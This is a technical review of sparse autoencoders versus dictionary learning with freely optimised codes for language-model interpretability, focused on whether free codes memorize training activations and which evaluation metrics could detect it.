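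Free codes learned a better dictionary than the encoder did from about a thousand points. The conditions were favourable, though, because the data had no noise and the dictionary had exactly as many atoms as there were features.

The ReLU limits how high the absolute scores for the codes can be. O'Neill and his coauthors drew the active coefficients from a standard normal distribution, so about half were negative, and a ReLU cannot output negative numbers. Even a code that got every positive coefficient right and returned zero for the rest would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with the true code. This limit does not apply to the scores for the atoms.

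### New codes on an SAE's dictionary

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of an SAE is at fault. They generated 5,000 training points from between 50 and 10,000 features, with ten active in each point and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each learned dictionary had as many atoms as features. Some of the test data combined features in unfamiliar ways. During training, the first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list, and in these tests it appeared only with features from the second half.

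They compared three ways of obtaining codes:

- the SAE's own encoder
- FISTA, the iterative solver introduced earlier, applied to the SAE's dictionary
- DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary with free codes

In the main comparison, the SAE's codes and the free codes on its dictionary both had an MCC of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. DL-FISTA reached about 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. FISTA with the true dictionary scored at least 0.83 at every size, even on unfamiliar combinations. A better solver therefore helped little when the dictionary was poor, and Barin-Pacela and her coauthors concluded that the dictionary was the bottleneck.

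Additional experiments in the same paper weaken this conclusion somewhat. The first comparison used a penalty of 0.1 for FISTA, a thousand times the penalty in SAE training. With 5,000 features and a better penalty, free codes on an SAE's dictionary reached about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the SAE's encoder. Even 0.4 is far below the 0.95 that the true dictionary allowed.

TopK SAEs were also an exception on small problems. With 100 features, their atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and free codes on this dictionary had an MCC of about 0.87 on unfamiliar combinations. In a separate experiment with 100 features, the TopK encoder's codes never had an MCC far above 0.45, even on familiar combinations. The encoder seems to have caused much of the poor performance of this type of SAE.

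Starting from a TopK SAE's dictionary sped up training with free codes. DL-FISTA reached a score of 0.94 within five rounds from that dictionary and in about 50 rounds from a random one. Both starting points led to the same final score.

A stronger encoder still failed on unfamiliar combinations. In a small example with three features in a plane, adding a hidden layer of 256 units made the codes almost perfect for the pairs in the training data. But the encoder assigned every point from the remaining pair to combinations from the training data. Once the dictionary is right, free codes do not depend on which combinations occurred in training.

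### As many atoms as data points

Barin-Pacela and her coauthors also varied the amount of training data, which comes closer to testing the overfitting claim. They used 100 features in 47 dimensions, 100 atoms, and between 100 and 100,000 training points. With 100 training points, there was one atom per point, so a dictionary that memorized the data would have had the lowest possible training loss.

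With 100 points, DL-FISTA had an MCC of about 0.5. With 1,000 it reached 0.98, and more data made little difference. ReLU and TopK SAEs improved only slightly over the whole range and levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45. SAEs with a JumpReLU encoder, which sets any value below a learned threshold to zero, fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

Free codes performed worse when data were scarce, as the overfitting claim predicts. But encoders scored no better than free codes at one data point per atom, and much worse at ten. This experiment had no noise and used the correct number of atoms, so it provides little evidence about dictionaries that are too large.

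The experiment on the number of features is harder to interpret. DL-FISTA's score dropped to about 0.3 with 10,000 features, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues took as evidence that large dictionaries are difficult to learn. However, they kept the training set at 5,000 points as the dictionary grew, so the number of points per atom fell from 100 to one half. Their results with 100 features show that this ratio matters a great deal. They did not run the larger sizes with proportionally more data, so the drop could be due to the size of the dictionary, the shortage of data per atom, or both.

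Complete memorization probably does not explain the drop, though. If feature directions are nearly at right angles, a data point made of ten features with random strengths has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the strongest of them. A dictionary of stored training points would therefore have scored nearly 0.5 when matched with the true atoms. With 5,000 features, DL-FISTA's atoms scored about 0.25, so they do not appear to be copies of the training data, although they did not match the true features.

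### Re-solving codes for language models

Nobody knows the true atoms of language model activations, so researchers rely on indirect measures. One is loss recovered, which measures how well the model still predicts text when a layer's activations are replaced with their reconstructions. A score of 0 means the model predicts no better than when the activations are set to zero, and a score of 1 means it predicts as well as with the original activations.

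Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this measure in a 2024 collection of research notes by Conmy, Nanda and several colleagues. In one note, Lewis Smith took SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, kept their dictionaries and replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit. After each pick, this variant of matching pursuit adjusts all the coefficients chosen so far with one gradient step and sets any negative ones to zero. A gradient step runs faster on SAE researchers' hardware than the exact refit in orthogonal matching pursuit.

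The new codes recovered considerably more of the loss than the encoders at the same L0. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly with the same solver, so the improvement depended on the SAE's atoms. Smith doesn't give the dictionary size or the number of training activations for this test, but found similar results at other points in the network and in larger models.

The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99. It beat dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when the new codes used far fewer atoms, such as 20. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that an SAE trained with too low an L0 mixes features. It also suggests that the best sparsity for learning a dictionary can differ from the best one for computing codes with it.

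A solver can reconstruct activations better than an encoder without detecting features better. For one interpretable feature Smith examined, the encoder and the solver agreed closely when the feature was strongly present but hardly at all when it was weak. A commenter guessed that most of the improvement came from "fiddly uninterpretable things at low activation levels", and proposed setting all small coefficients to zero for both methods and checking whether the solver still did better. Smith had inspected a few features by hand and seen no obvious difference in interpretability, but this is too little evidence to rule out the commenter's explanation.

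None of this is evidence about overfitting, because gradient pursuit never changed the atoms. Smith chose to leave dictionary learning with free codes for later. He thought the field lacked good ways to compare dictionaries, and he shared the worry of Bricken and colleagues that this method might find features the network does not use. He thought re-solving the codes carried much less of this risk because an SAE had already learned the atoms.

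### Early dictionaries with free codes

Researchers used free codes on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, before SAEs became popular. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 12-layer language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. They learned one dictionary for all layers, using FISTA to compute nonnegative codes for 200 activations at a time. They tried L1 penalties between 0.03 and 3 and chose 0.27. They also gave frequent words less weight when updating the atoms, so that words like "the" would not dominate.

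One atom responded to the word "left" in the sense of departing. In the input to the first layer, its coefficient was about the same for every meaning of the word, but by the fourth layer it separated the verb from other uses almost perfectly. On a corpus with human labels, a simple classifier given only this coefficient had an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained for the task. F1 combines precision and recall. Other atoms responded to lists of adjectives, measurements followed by a conversion in parentheses, or text that repeats itself.

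These atoms each responded to many words rather than to a single training example. For several atoms, at least 95% of the 200 words that activated the atom most strongly in a given layer fitted the same pattern. With one atom per data point, each of those words would have its own atom. The paper presents only selected examples, so they do not show how common such atoms were in the dictionary.

O'Neill and colleagues later made a more direct comparison on GPT-2. They trained three models on the same 406 million tokens: an SAE, an autoencoder with an MLP encoder, and a dictionary with free codes. All three had 16,896 atoms for 768-dimensional activations, so only the method differed. They computed the free codes with 100 steps per batch of the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), in which active coefficients suppress those of overlapping atoms.

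| Method | Normalised squared error | L0 | Median F1 of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Free codes (LCA) | 0.070 | about 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The free codes had a higher error but also used about half as many atoms as the SAE, so the first two columns do not show which method is better. None of the free coefficients was exactly zero, so the L0 of 18.6 excludes values below 0.00001.

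For the last column, O'Neill and his coauthors sampled 500 atoms from each dictionary. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each atom from the ten test-set tokens that most activated it. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the atom. The free-code atoms were about as easy to explain as the SAE's, so they had not obviously collapsed into atoms that each describe one training example.

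This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if half the examples in such a test activate the atom, answering yes every time gives an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the median for either the SAE or the free codes. The authors also suspected that they had not trained the free-code dictionary well. Their strongest result is that the MLP's atoms were the easiest to explain, which is evidence against the idea that interpretable features require a one-layer encoder.

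### Free codes at larger scale

The amount of computation required was one of the main reasons researchers abandoned the classical algorithms. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, tried to solve this problem by speeding up K-SVD, which updates one atom at a time. Their version computes the codes with matching pursuit. It then updates each atom using only the activations in the current batch whose codes include it. The new atom is the direction that best explains the part of those activations that the other atoms leave unexplained.

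Most of the speed comes from computing the inner products between all pairs of atoms, and between atoms and activations, only once per batch. After that, each step of matching pursuit takes little more than a search for the largest value and a vector addition. Valentin and his coauthors also update many atoms at once on separate processors, which changes the algorithm slightly but hardly slows its convergence. A full run with 4,096 atoms takes about 8 minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days for ordinary K-SVD.

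The experiments used 2.6 million activations for training from each of two models, Gemma 2 (2,304 dimensions) and a small Pythia model (768 dimensions). The dictionaries had 4,096 or 16,384 atoms, and each code used 20, 40 or 80 of them. Training consisted of 40 batches of 65,536 activations, about 2.6 million in total, so the algorithm apparently used each activation only once.

Memorization could begin in such a run if only one activation in a batch uses an atom, because the update then turns the atom into a scaled copy of whatever the other atoms leave unexplained in that activation. With 4,096 atoms and 20 per code, however, an average of 320 activations use each atom in every batch, and the next batch contains different activations. The update can still fit a rarely used atom to very few examples, but the dictionary as a whole has little opportunity to store its data.

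Valentin and his coauthors evaluated their dictionaries with SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. On Gemma 2 with 4,096 atoms, the dictionaries beat standard ReLU SAEs on nearly every test except automated interpretability, which is scored in much the same way as O'Neill's explanations. They were also generally competitive with newer types of SAE, again except on interpretability. Some of the tests use separate data. One, for example, trains classifiers on the codes to recognise topics or sentiment in labelled text. A dictionary that was useful only for its own training activations should have done badly on such a test.

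The SAEs in this comparison came from the benchmark's creators, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the codes. The authors take the similar scores as a possible sign that both methods are close to the best achievable result. The scores could also be similar because the tests do not distinguish well between dictionaries.

The one clear defect Valentin and colleagues found was that many of their atoms had a near-duplicate pointing in almost exactly the same direction, especially when codes used few atoms. SAEs had fewer near-duplicates. These are not evidence of memorization, since several atoms can lie near the same general feature, but they show that free codes can waste atoms. To reduce duplication, Valentin and colleagues divided the dictionary into groups and trained each group on what the previous groups had left unexplained. This made the atoms more distinct and improved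 interpretability, but slightly worsened loss recovered.

Valentin and his coauthors also cite a theoretical result on the amount of data needed for dictionary learning. When the codes and noise are Gaussian, the minimum number of data points grows with the square of the number of atoms. By that rule, going from 4,096 to 16,384 atoms would take 16 times as much data. They used 2.6 million activations for both sizes because more data had not improved their preliminary measures.

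Their work addresses the objection about compute better than the one about overfitting. In a Stanford AI Lab blog post, they give scale and strength as the reasons Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs, and do not mention overfitting.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used much less data in their own test on language models. They trained DL-FISTA on 50,000 tokens from another small Pythia model, using a dictionary of 2,048 atoms for its 512-dimensional activations. Classifiers using the DL-FISTA codes reached an average accuracy of 92.38% on held-out text from eight datasets, compared with 92.21% for both an SAE's codes and the raw activations. On Gemma 2, with 16,384 atoms, the averages were 95.79% for DL-FISTA, 94.63% for a TopK SAE and 95.62% for the raw activations.

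Free codes remained useful on new text even with only about 24 training activations per atom. But classification accuracy depends little on what the atoms are. The reconstruction is a linear function of the code, so whenever the reconstruction is accurate, a linear classifier can do almost as well with the code as with the activation, even if the dictionary consists of stored examples.

### A dictionary made of stored activations

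In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) deliberately store examples, building a dictionary entirely from activations that the language model produced on training text. They wanted an alternative to SAEs that needed less compute, and their method uses no encoder or gradient descent.

Before training, the researcher chooses how many atoms a code may use and how much squared error is acceptable. The algorithm then works as follows:

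1. Start with a small dictionary, for example of common activations, each scaled to length 1.
2. Take a batch of new activations and code each one with matching pursuit, using the atoms collected so far.
3. Calculate the squared error of each reconstruction.
4. If the error is above the limit, scale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary. Otherwise, discard the activation.
5. Remove duplicates, which can arise when one batch contains several similar activations, and continue with the next batch.

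Atoms never change after they enter the dictionary. A stricter error limit leads to more atoms, so the researcher sets the dictionary's size only indirectly.

The rule differs from plain memorization when codes may combine several atoms, because other activations can then reuse a stored example. Take the activations (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and suppose the dictionary starts with (1, 1), scaled to length 1, and the limit on the squared error is 0.1. The best reconstruction of (1, 2) from this atom has an error of 0.5, so (1, 2) becomes the second atom. If codes may use only one atom, (2, 1) also has an error of 0.5 and becomes the third, so the dictionary memorizes all three activations. If codes may use two atoms and the solver refits its coefficients, it can rebuild (2, 1) exactly as three times (1, 1) minus (1, 2), so the algorithm discards (2, 1).

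Leask and colleagues processed about a million 8,192-dimensional activations from the language model Llama 3.1 70B and kept 17,939 of them, roughly 1.8%, as dictionary atoms. They then applied the dictionary to text from a different part of the dataset, using 40 atoms per code.

Some atoms were exact copies of training activations but still behaved like general features. One came from the word "surprising" and also responded strongly to "astounds" and "Unbelievable". Another came from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, but it responded to the subject of the passage rather than to the word. The authors chose these examples because they were interesting, and they warn that the text an atom came from can be a misleading label for it.

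ITDA reached its best performance after 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs in the comparison had trained on hundreds of millions. On two Pythia models it generally recovered more of the loss than ReLU SAEs but less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. Its interpretability scores were often comparable to those of ReLU SAEs and below those of the best newer types.

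On Pythia, a dictionary made only of training activations can match or beat a standard SAE at reconstructing activations it did not store. Good reconstruction of new data therefore does not rule out that the atoms are stored examples. The memorizing solution is useless because different activations do not share atoms, so finding a training activation among the atoms is not enough to call a dictionary useless.

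### How much data each atom had

None of these experiments shows free codes memorizing language model activations. But none was designed to look for it, and most used far too much data for complete memorization to be possible.

| Study | Language model | Training activations | Atoms | Activations per atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | GPT-2 | 406 million | 16,896 | 24,000 |
| Valentin and colleagues | Gemma 2 | 2.6 million | 4,096 or 16,384 | 640 or 160 |
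| Leask and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 1 million | 17,939 | 56 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Pythia | 50,000 | 2,048 | 24 |

Even in the last row, the dictionary could have stored only about 4% of the training activations. These studies are therefore evidence that free codes can learn usable dictionaries when there is plenty of data. They are not evidence about the experiments behind the 2023 reports of overfitting, which probably used small networks and small datasets.

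A direct test would train free codes and an SAE on the same activations, with dictionaries ranging from much smaller than the dataset to equally large, and compare the atoms of each with the training data. This would take little compute, since DB-KSVD processes 65,536 activations in about 17 seconds with 16,384 atoms and 20 atoms per code. That batch has only four activations per atom, so running DB-KSVD repeatedly on it alone would give free codes a real chance to memorize.

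## What reconstruction and sparsity scores miss

A dictionary that stores its training data gets the best possible result on nearly every standard measurement. The table compares the scores of such a dictionary on that data with those of a dictionary of the true features. It assumes noiseless activations that each combine k features, with k at least 2.

| Measurement | Memorizing dictionary | True features |
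|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Variance explained | 100% | 100% |
| L0 | 1 | k |
| L1 sum | The total length of the activations, the lowest possible | Higher |
| Loss recovered | 1 | 1 |
| Unused atoms | None | None |

Reconstruction error, variance explained and loss recovered depend only on the rebuilt activations, so two dictionaries that produce the same reconstructions get the same scores. This is true even for loss recovered, which is measured from the network's output, because the later layers receive only the rebuilt vector. If that vector matches the original exactly, the output will too, whichever atoms were used to build it.

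L0 and L1 depend only on the codes, so neither penalizes a private atom for every data point.

Researchers count unused atoms to detect wasted capacity, but a memorizing dictionary has none, because each atom encodes exactly one data point. In practice, the count depends on how many activations the check covers. Bricken and colleagues looked for atoms that had been silent for 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million activations. If a dictionary had memorized all 8 billion of their activations, almost 99% of its atoms would have been silent in any such window. On a dataset of 10,000 points with repeated passes, the same check would find no silent atoms.

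Even when nothing has been memorized, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the learned atoms match the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

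Scores based on how well a network still performs its task may be even less sensitive. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely. Image classification hardly got worse until the rounded activations explained only about 80% of the original variance. They also found that held-out reconstruction kept improving as they added atoms or allowed more atoms per code, and concluded that reconstruction alone cannot rank methods.

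### How often each atom fires

Firing frequencies immediately reveal exact memorization, because each atom in a memorizing dictionary fires on only one of the N training points.

Many atoms in an ordinary SAE fire far more often than they would if the dictionary had memorized its data. Dorrell tested an SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on GPT-2, on a sample of 65,024 tokens. About 3,700 atoms fired on more than 0.5% of the tokens, or at least 325 times each, and 8,800 fired on more than 0.2%. A dictionary that had memorized this sample would have up to 65,024 atoms, each firing once. Bricken and colleagues called the number of active atoms and their firing rates "an extremely useful guide" for judging their own dictionaries, although they did not fully understand the pattern.

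The researcher has to measure the firing frequencies on the training data. The average firing frequency of a dictionary's atoms is always L0 divided by the number of atoms. If a dictionary of 10,000 stored points codes each new activation with 20 atoms, each atom fires on one activation in 500 on average, the same as in any other dictionary of that size with the same L0.

A few rare atoms do not prove memorization, since real features can also be rare. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the rarest features occurred about once in 316,000 activations. Bricken and colleagues found a suspicious cluster of atoms that fired on roughly one token in ten million. Even at that rate, each atom would have fired about 800 times over the whole training set, so these atoms were not memories of single data points.

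Partial memorization is harder to recognise. An atom that fires on five nearly identical activations could represent a small memorized cluster or a rare feature, and its firing frequency is the same either way. Repeated inputs hide memorization completely. If a dictionary stores the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, the atom for "the" fires as often as the word appears, so the firing frequencies look normal.

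### New data and the number of atoms allowed

Testing the dictionary on activations it has not stored can reveal memorization, depending on how many atoms each new code may use.

Suppose a dictionary's atoms are 10,000 stored training activations of 768 numbers each, pointing in random directions, so there is no structure to learn. With one atom per code, the dictionary explains 100% of the variance on the training data but only about 2% on new activations from the same source, an obvious gap. If the researcher instead picks the 40 atoms that align best with each new activation and fits their coefficients together, the dictionary explains a little over a third of the variance. With 768 atoms it explains all of the variance, because 768 stored vectors in random directions span the whole space.

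When the data have structure, far fewer atoms are enough. The earlier memorizing dictionary was built from the activations (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), so (3, 4) is new to it. But (3, 4) is (1, 2) plus twice (1, 1), so two stored atoms rebuild it exactly, with an L1 sum of about 5.06. The true atoms also need two coefficients, and their L1 sum is 7. On this new activation, the memorizing dictionary therefore has the same error and L0 as the true one, and a lower L1.

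The same thing happens in a trained network: the dictionaries of Leask and colleagues rebuild new activations from several stored ones.

The remedy is to hold L0 at its training value, or at least to report it for both datasets. If a dictionary needs one atom per code on its training data and 40 on new data, the increase in L0 reveals the memorization even if the reconstruction error barely changes. An SAE doesn't need this precaution because its encoder is frozen, so ordinary held-out error is enough to detect memorization in the ReLU encoder constructed earlier.

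The new data also must not repeat text from the training data. If licence notices and other boilerplate appear in both, a memorizing dictionary could score perfectly on that part of the test.

### Counting the bits

Description length, the bit count introduced earlier, penalizes memorization only if it includes the bits needed to store the dictionary.

Suppose there are 10,000 activations with d = 768, and every number takes 8 bits. The raw data take 10,000 × 768 × 8 bits, or about 61.4 million. With a memorizing dictionary, the code for each activation takes about 21 bits, with 13.3 to identify one of the 10,000 atoms and 8 for its coefficient. The dictionary contains as many numbers as the data, so it also takes about 61.4 million bits.

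For comparison, suppose 1,000 shared atoms could rebuild the same data equally well with 20 atoms per code. Each coefficient then needs 10 bits to identify its atom and 8 for its value.

| Description | Codes (million bits) | Dictionary (million bits) | Total (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | – | – | 61.4 |
| Memorizing dictionary | 0.2 | 61.4 | 61.7 |
| 1,000 shared atoms | 3.6 | 6.1 | 9.7 |

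If only the codes are counted, the memorizing dictionary gives a description about 17 times shorter than the shared dictionary does. With the dictionary included, its description is more than six times longer than the shared one's and slightly longer than the raw data, so it achieves no compression. The full count also reflects partial memorization. With one atom for every ten activations, the dictionary alone takes 614 bits per activation.

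The best-known version of this idea for SAEs, by Ayonrinde and colleagues, counts only the codes in practice. Their procedure, MDL-SAEs (for minimal description length), works as follows:

1. Choose how much error is acceptable.
2. Train a set of SAEs that stay within that limit.
3. Round the coefficients as coarsely as the limit allows.
4. For each atom, compute the entropy of its coefficient, which is the average number of bits needed to send it, and add these up.
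5. Select the SAE with the smallest sum.

For the memorizing dictionary in the example, step 4 gives 14.7 bits per activation, even less than 21 bits. Each atom's coefficient is zero on 9,999 activations and nonzero on the other one, so its entropy is about 0.0015 bits, and step 4 adds this up over 10,000 atoms. The formula assumes that the receiver already has a list of each coefficient's possible values, so it counts no bits for the nonzero value itself.

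Yet on MNIST the procedure selected reusable pen strokes over atoms that looked like whole stored digits. This is partly due to the error limit. For small datasets, Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend using the test error in step 1, as they did here. A dictionary that stored its training images and could use only one of them per code would probably exceed the limit and never reach step 4. Held-out data therefore rule out exact memorization here, and the procedure uses the bit count to choose among the remaining SAEs. If the limit were on training error instead, the memorizing dictionary would win easily.

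(Ayonrinde and colleagues also mention that they trained most of these SAEs for more than 1,000 passes over the data and stopped early "in cases of overfitting". A constrained encoder did not prevent overfitting on a small dataset.)

A newer definition by Fel and colleagues includes the dictionary. For each activation, it sums the bits needed to encode which atoms are active, their coefficients, and the reconstruction error, plus the dictionary's bits divided by N. At 8 bits per number, this last term is about 0.07 bits per activation for the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, so leaving it out normally does no harm. For a memorizing dictionary with 768 dimensions, it is 6,144 bits per activation, regardless of the amount of data.

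Fel and colleagues used their definition to compare ordinary SAEs with a method that groups atoms into small blocks, and the block method gave shorter descriptions of DINOv3's activations. They did not use the definition to look for memorization, but it would work for that too.

Training can also include a penalty for each atom. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds each atom's largest coefficient across the dataset to the usual loss, and interprets this term as a penalty for introducing the atom. In the three-point example, the two true atoms each have a largest coefficient of 2, for a total of 4. The three memorized atoms have largest coefficients of 1.41, 2.24 and 2.24, for a total of 5.89.

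The memorized atoms still have the lower L1 sum, 5.89 against 8, so the weights determine which set has the lower total loss. With exact codes, the true atoms have the lower loss only if the L1 penalty's weight is less than about 0.89 times the new term's. More data would favor the true atoms, because the new term stays at 4 for them as long as the features never get stronger, while every new direction adds another atom to the memorizing dictionary.

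### Anthropic's "total information"

In May 2023, Bricken and several colleagues at Anthropic proposed defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations, to help decide how many atoms a dictionary should have. To measure simplicity, they sorted the entries of the code and dictionary matrices into histograms with 100 bins, computed how many bits each entry needs given how common its bin is, and added up the bits. A larger dictionary takes more bits to write down, but it may allow sparser codes that take fewer.

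In their test on artificial data, described earlier, they plotted reconstruction error against total information, and the curve "bounced" at the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that size gave the best trade-offs between the two. The researchers thought a similar bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find. Ayonrinde and colleagues later reported one in their own description length on MNIST, which is real data but not neural activations.

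By October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found that total information, the measure they invented, did not generally track how interpretable the atoms seemed or how sparse the codes were when they used it on a real language model. A run with hundreds of active atoms per token and a low reconstruction error could have less total information than a sparser run with a higher error. They instead combined reading examples, checking firing frequencies, watching the reconstruction error and testing on artificial data.

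Total information could still expose a memorizing dictionary, even if it is a poor guide to which of several ordinary dictionaries is easiest to interpret. The dictionaries compared were all tiny next to the 8 billion activations, so their share of the total was negligible and the comparison depended almost entirely on the codes and errors. If a dictionary grew with the data, its share would dominate the total, as in the example with 10,000 points.

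### Optimality tests on a real SAE

Dorrell instead checks whether an SAE satisfies conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet. The simplest condition concerns two atoms, A and B. Dorrell finds B's largest coefficient among the tokens where A is off and divides it by B's average coefficient over all tokens. The pair passes if the result is at least 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two atoms.

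If the atoms are at right angles, for example, B has to reach at least its own average activation on some token where A is off. A pair fails if B fires only when A does, unless the two atoms point in exactly the same direction. An atom for Labradors, for instance, would fire only when an atom for dogs does.

The SAE was trained on GPT-2's layer 8 activations on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On that kind of text, none of 14 million pairs failed, and neither did any of the larger sets Dorrell tried, of up to 100 atoms. English Wikipedia produced no failing pairs either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One atom responded to foreign words inside English text. On French Wikipedia it fired so widely that it was active whenever an atom for words like "as" was active, although the two had almost always fired separately on English web text.

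Applying the same SAE to other layers of GPT-2 also produced failed pairs: 146 at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and three at layer 10. The count is only a rough gauge of how badly a dictionary fits, since only three pairs failed at layer 10 even though the SAE's reconstructions there were worse than always guessing the average activation.

These conditions cannot detect memorization on the training data, because the memorizing dictionary is a global optimum of the loss and must satisfy them. With 10,000 stored points, each atom fires once, at 10,000 times its own average, while the condition never requires more than 2 times. Dorrell also computes a score for sets of 100 atoms, which must be at most 1. For the atoms closest to failing, the GPT-2 SAE had a median score of about 0.2 on English text. The memorizing dictionary would score at most 0.02, so it would appear further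 from failing than the real SAE.

Dorrell states that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Checking them takes little effort and can warn someone using an SAE on unfamiliar text that the dictionary does not suit the data. Ruling out that mismatch does not show that the dictionary's atoms are general.

### Would interpretability scores catch it?

Automated interpretability scores measure how well one language model can predict an atom's activity from another model's explanation of it. When researchers first applied this method to learned dictionaries in 2023, they compared the atoms with single neurons, random directions, and directions from classical methods such as principal component analysis. These baselines show whether learned atoms are easier to explain than arbitrary directions, but they don't test for memorization because none of them consists of stored activations.

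The procedure would not work on a memorizing dictionary with one-hot codes. One typical version collected the 20 text fragments that activated an atom most strongly, wrote the explanation from five of them, and tested it on five others plus five random fragments in which the atom was also active. A memorized atom is active on only one token in one fragment, which leaves no fragments for testing the explanation. Software that skips atoms with too few examples would skip the whole dictionary. A researcher could detect the problem by noticing this, but not from the average score.

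Scoring yes-or-no predictions on random text has the opposite weakness. If the explanation is "this exact sentence", the predicting model labels all other text "inactive" and is always right.

If codes can combine several atoms, stored activations respond to many inputs and the procedure runs normally, as it did for Leask and colleagues. But they urge caution about the scores because the benchmark is new and may not suit methods other than SAEs.

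Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give a further reason not to rely on these scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models. Since the random models had learned nothing, a good score does not show that an explanation describes something a model has learned. They recommend routinely including such random baselines.

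Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and instead restricted what the SAE could learn. They trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on Gemma 2, freezing either the atoms or the encoder's weights at random values. In a milder version, the atoms could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These restricted SAEs reached an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and also came close on tests of classification and of editing the model's behaviour.

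The mild version still leaves considerable room for learning, because an atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction. Neither study shows directly that a memorizing dictionary would score well, since random directions are not stored activations. But both show that a dictionary can score well even if its atoms reveal little about what the network has learned. The matching control for memorization would be a dictionary of randomly chosen training activations, with the same number of atoms and the same L0 as the dictionary under test.

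Even that control might not help with the dictionary that stores GPT-2's token embeddings. Its atoms would be very easy to explain, since each stands for one token, and it would pass the tests of firing frequency and held-out data. It would also score well on a full bit count, because each token needs at most 16 bits and the dictionary's 309 million bits add only about 0.3 bits per token over a billion tokens. A researcher would have to compare the atoms with the embedding table to recognise what the dictionary stores.
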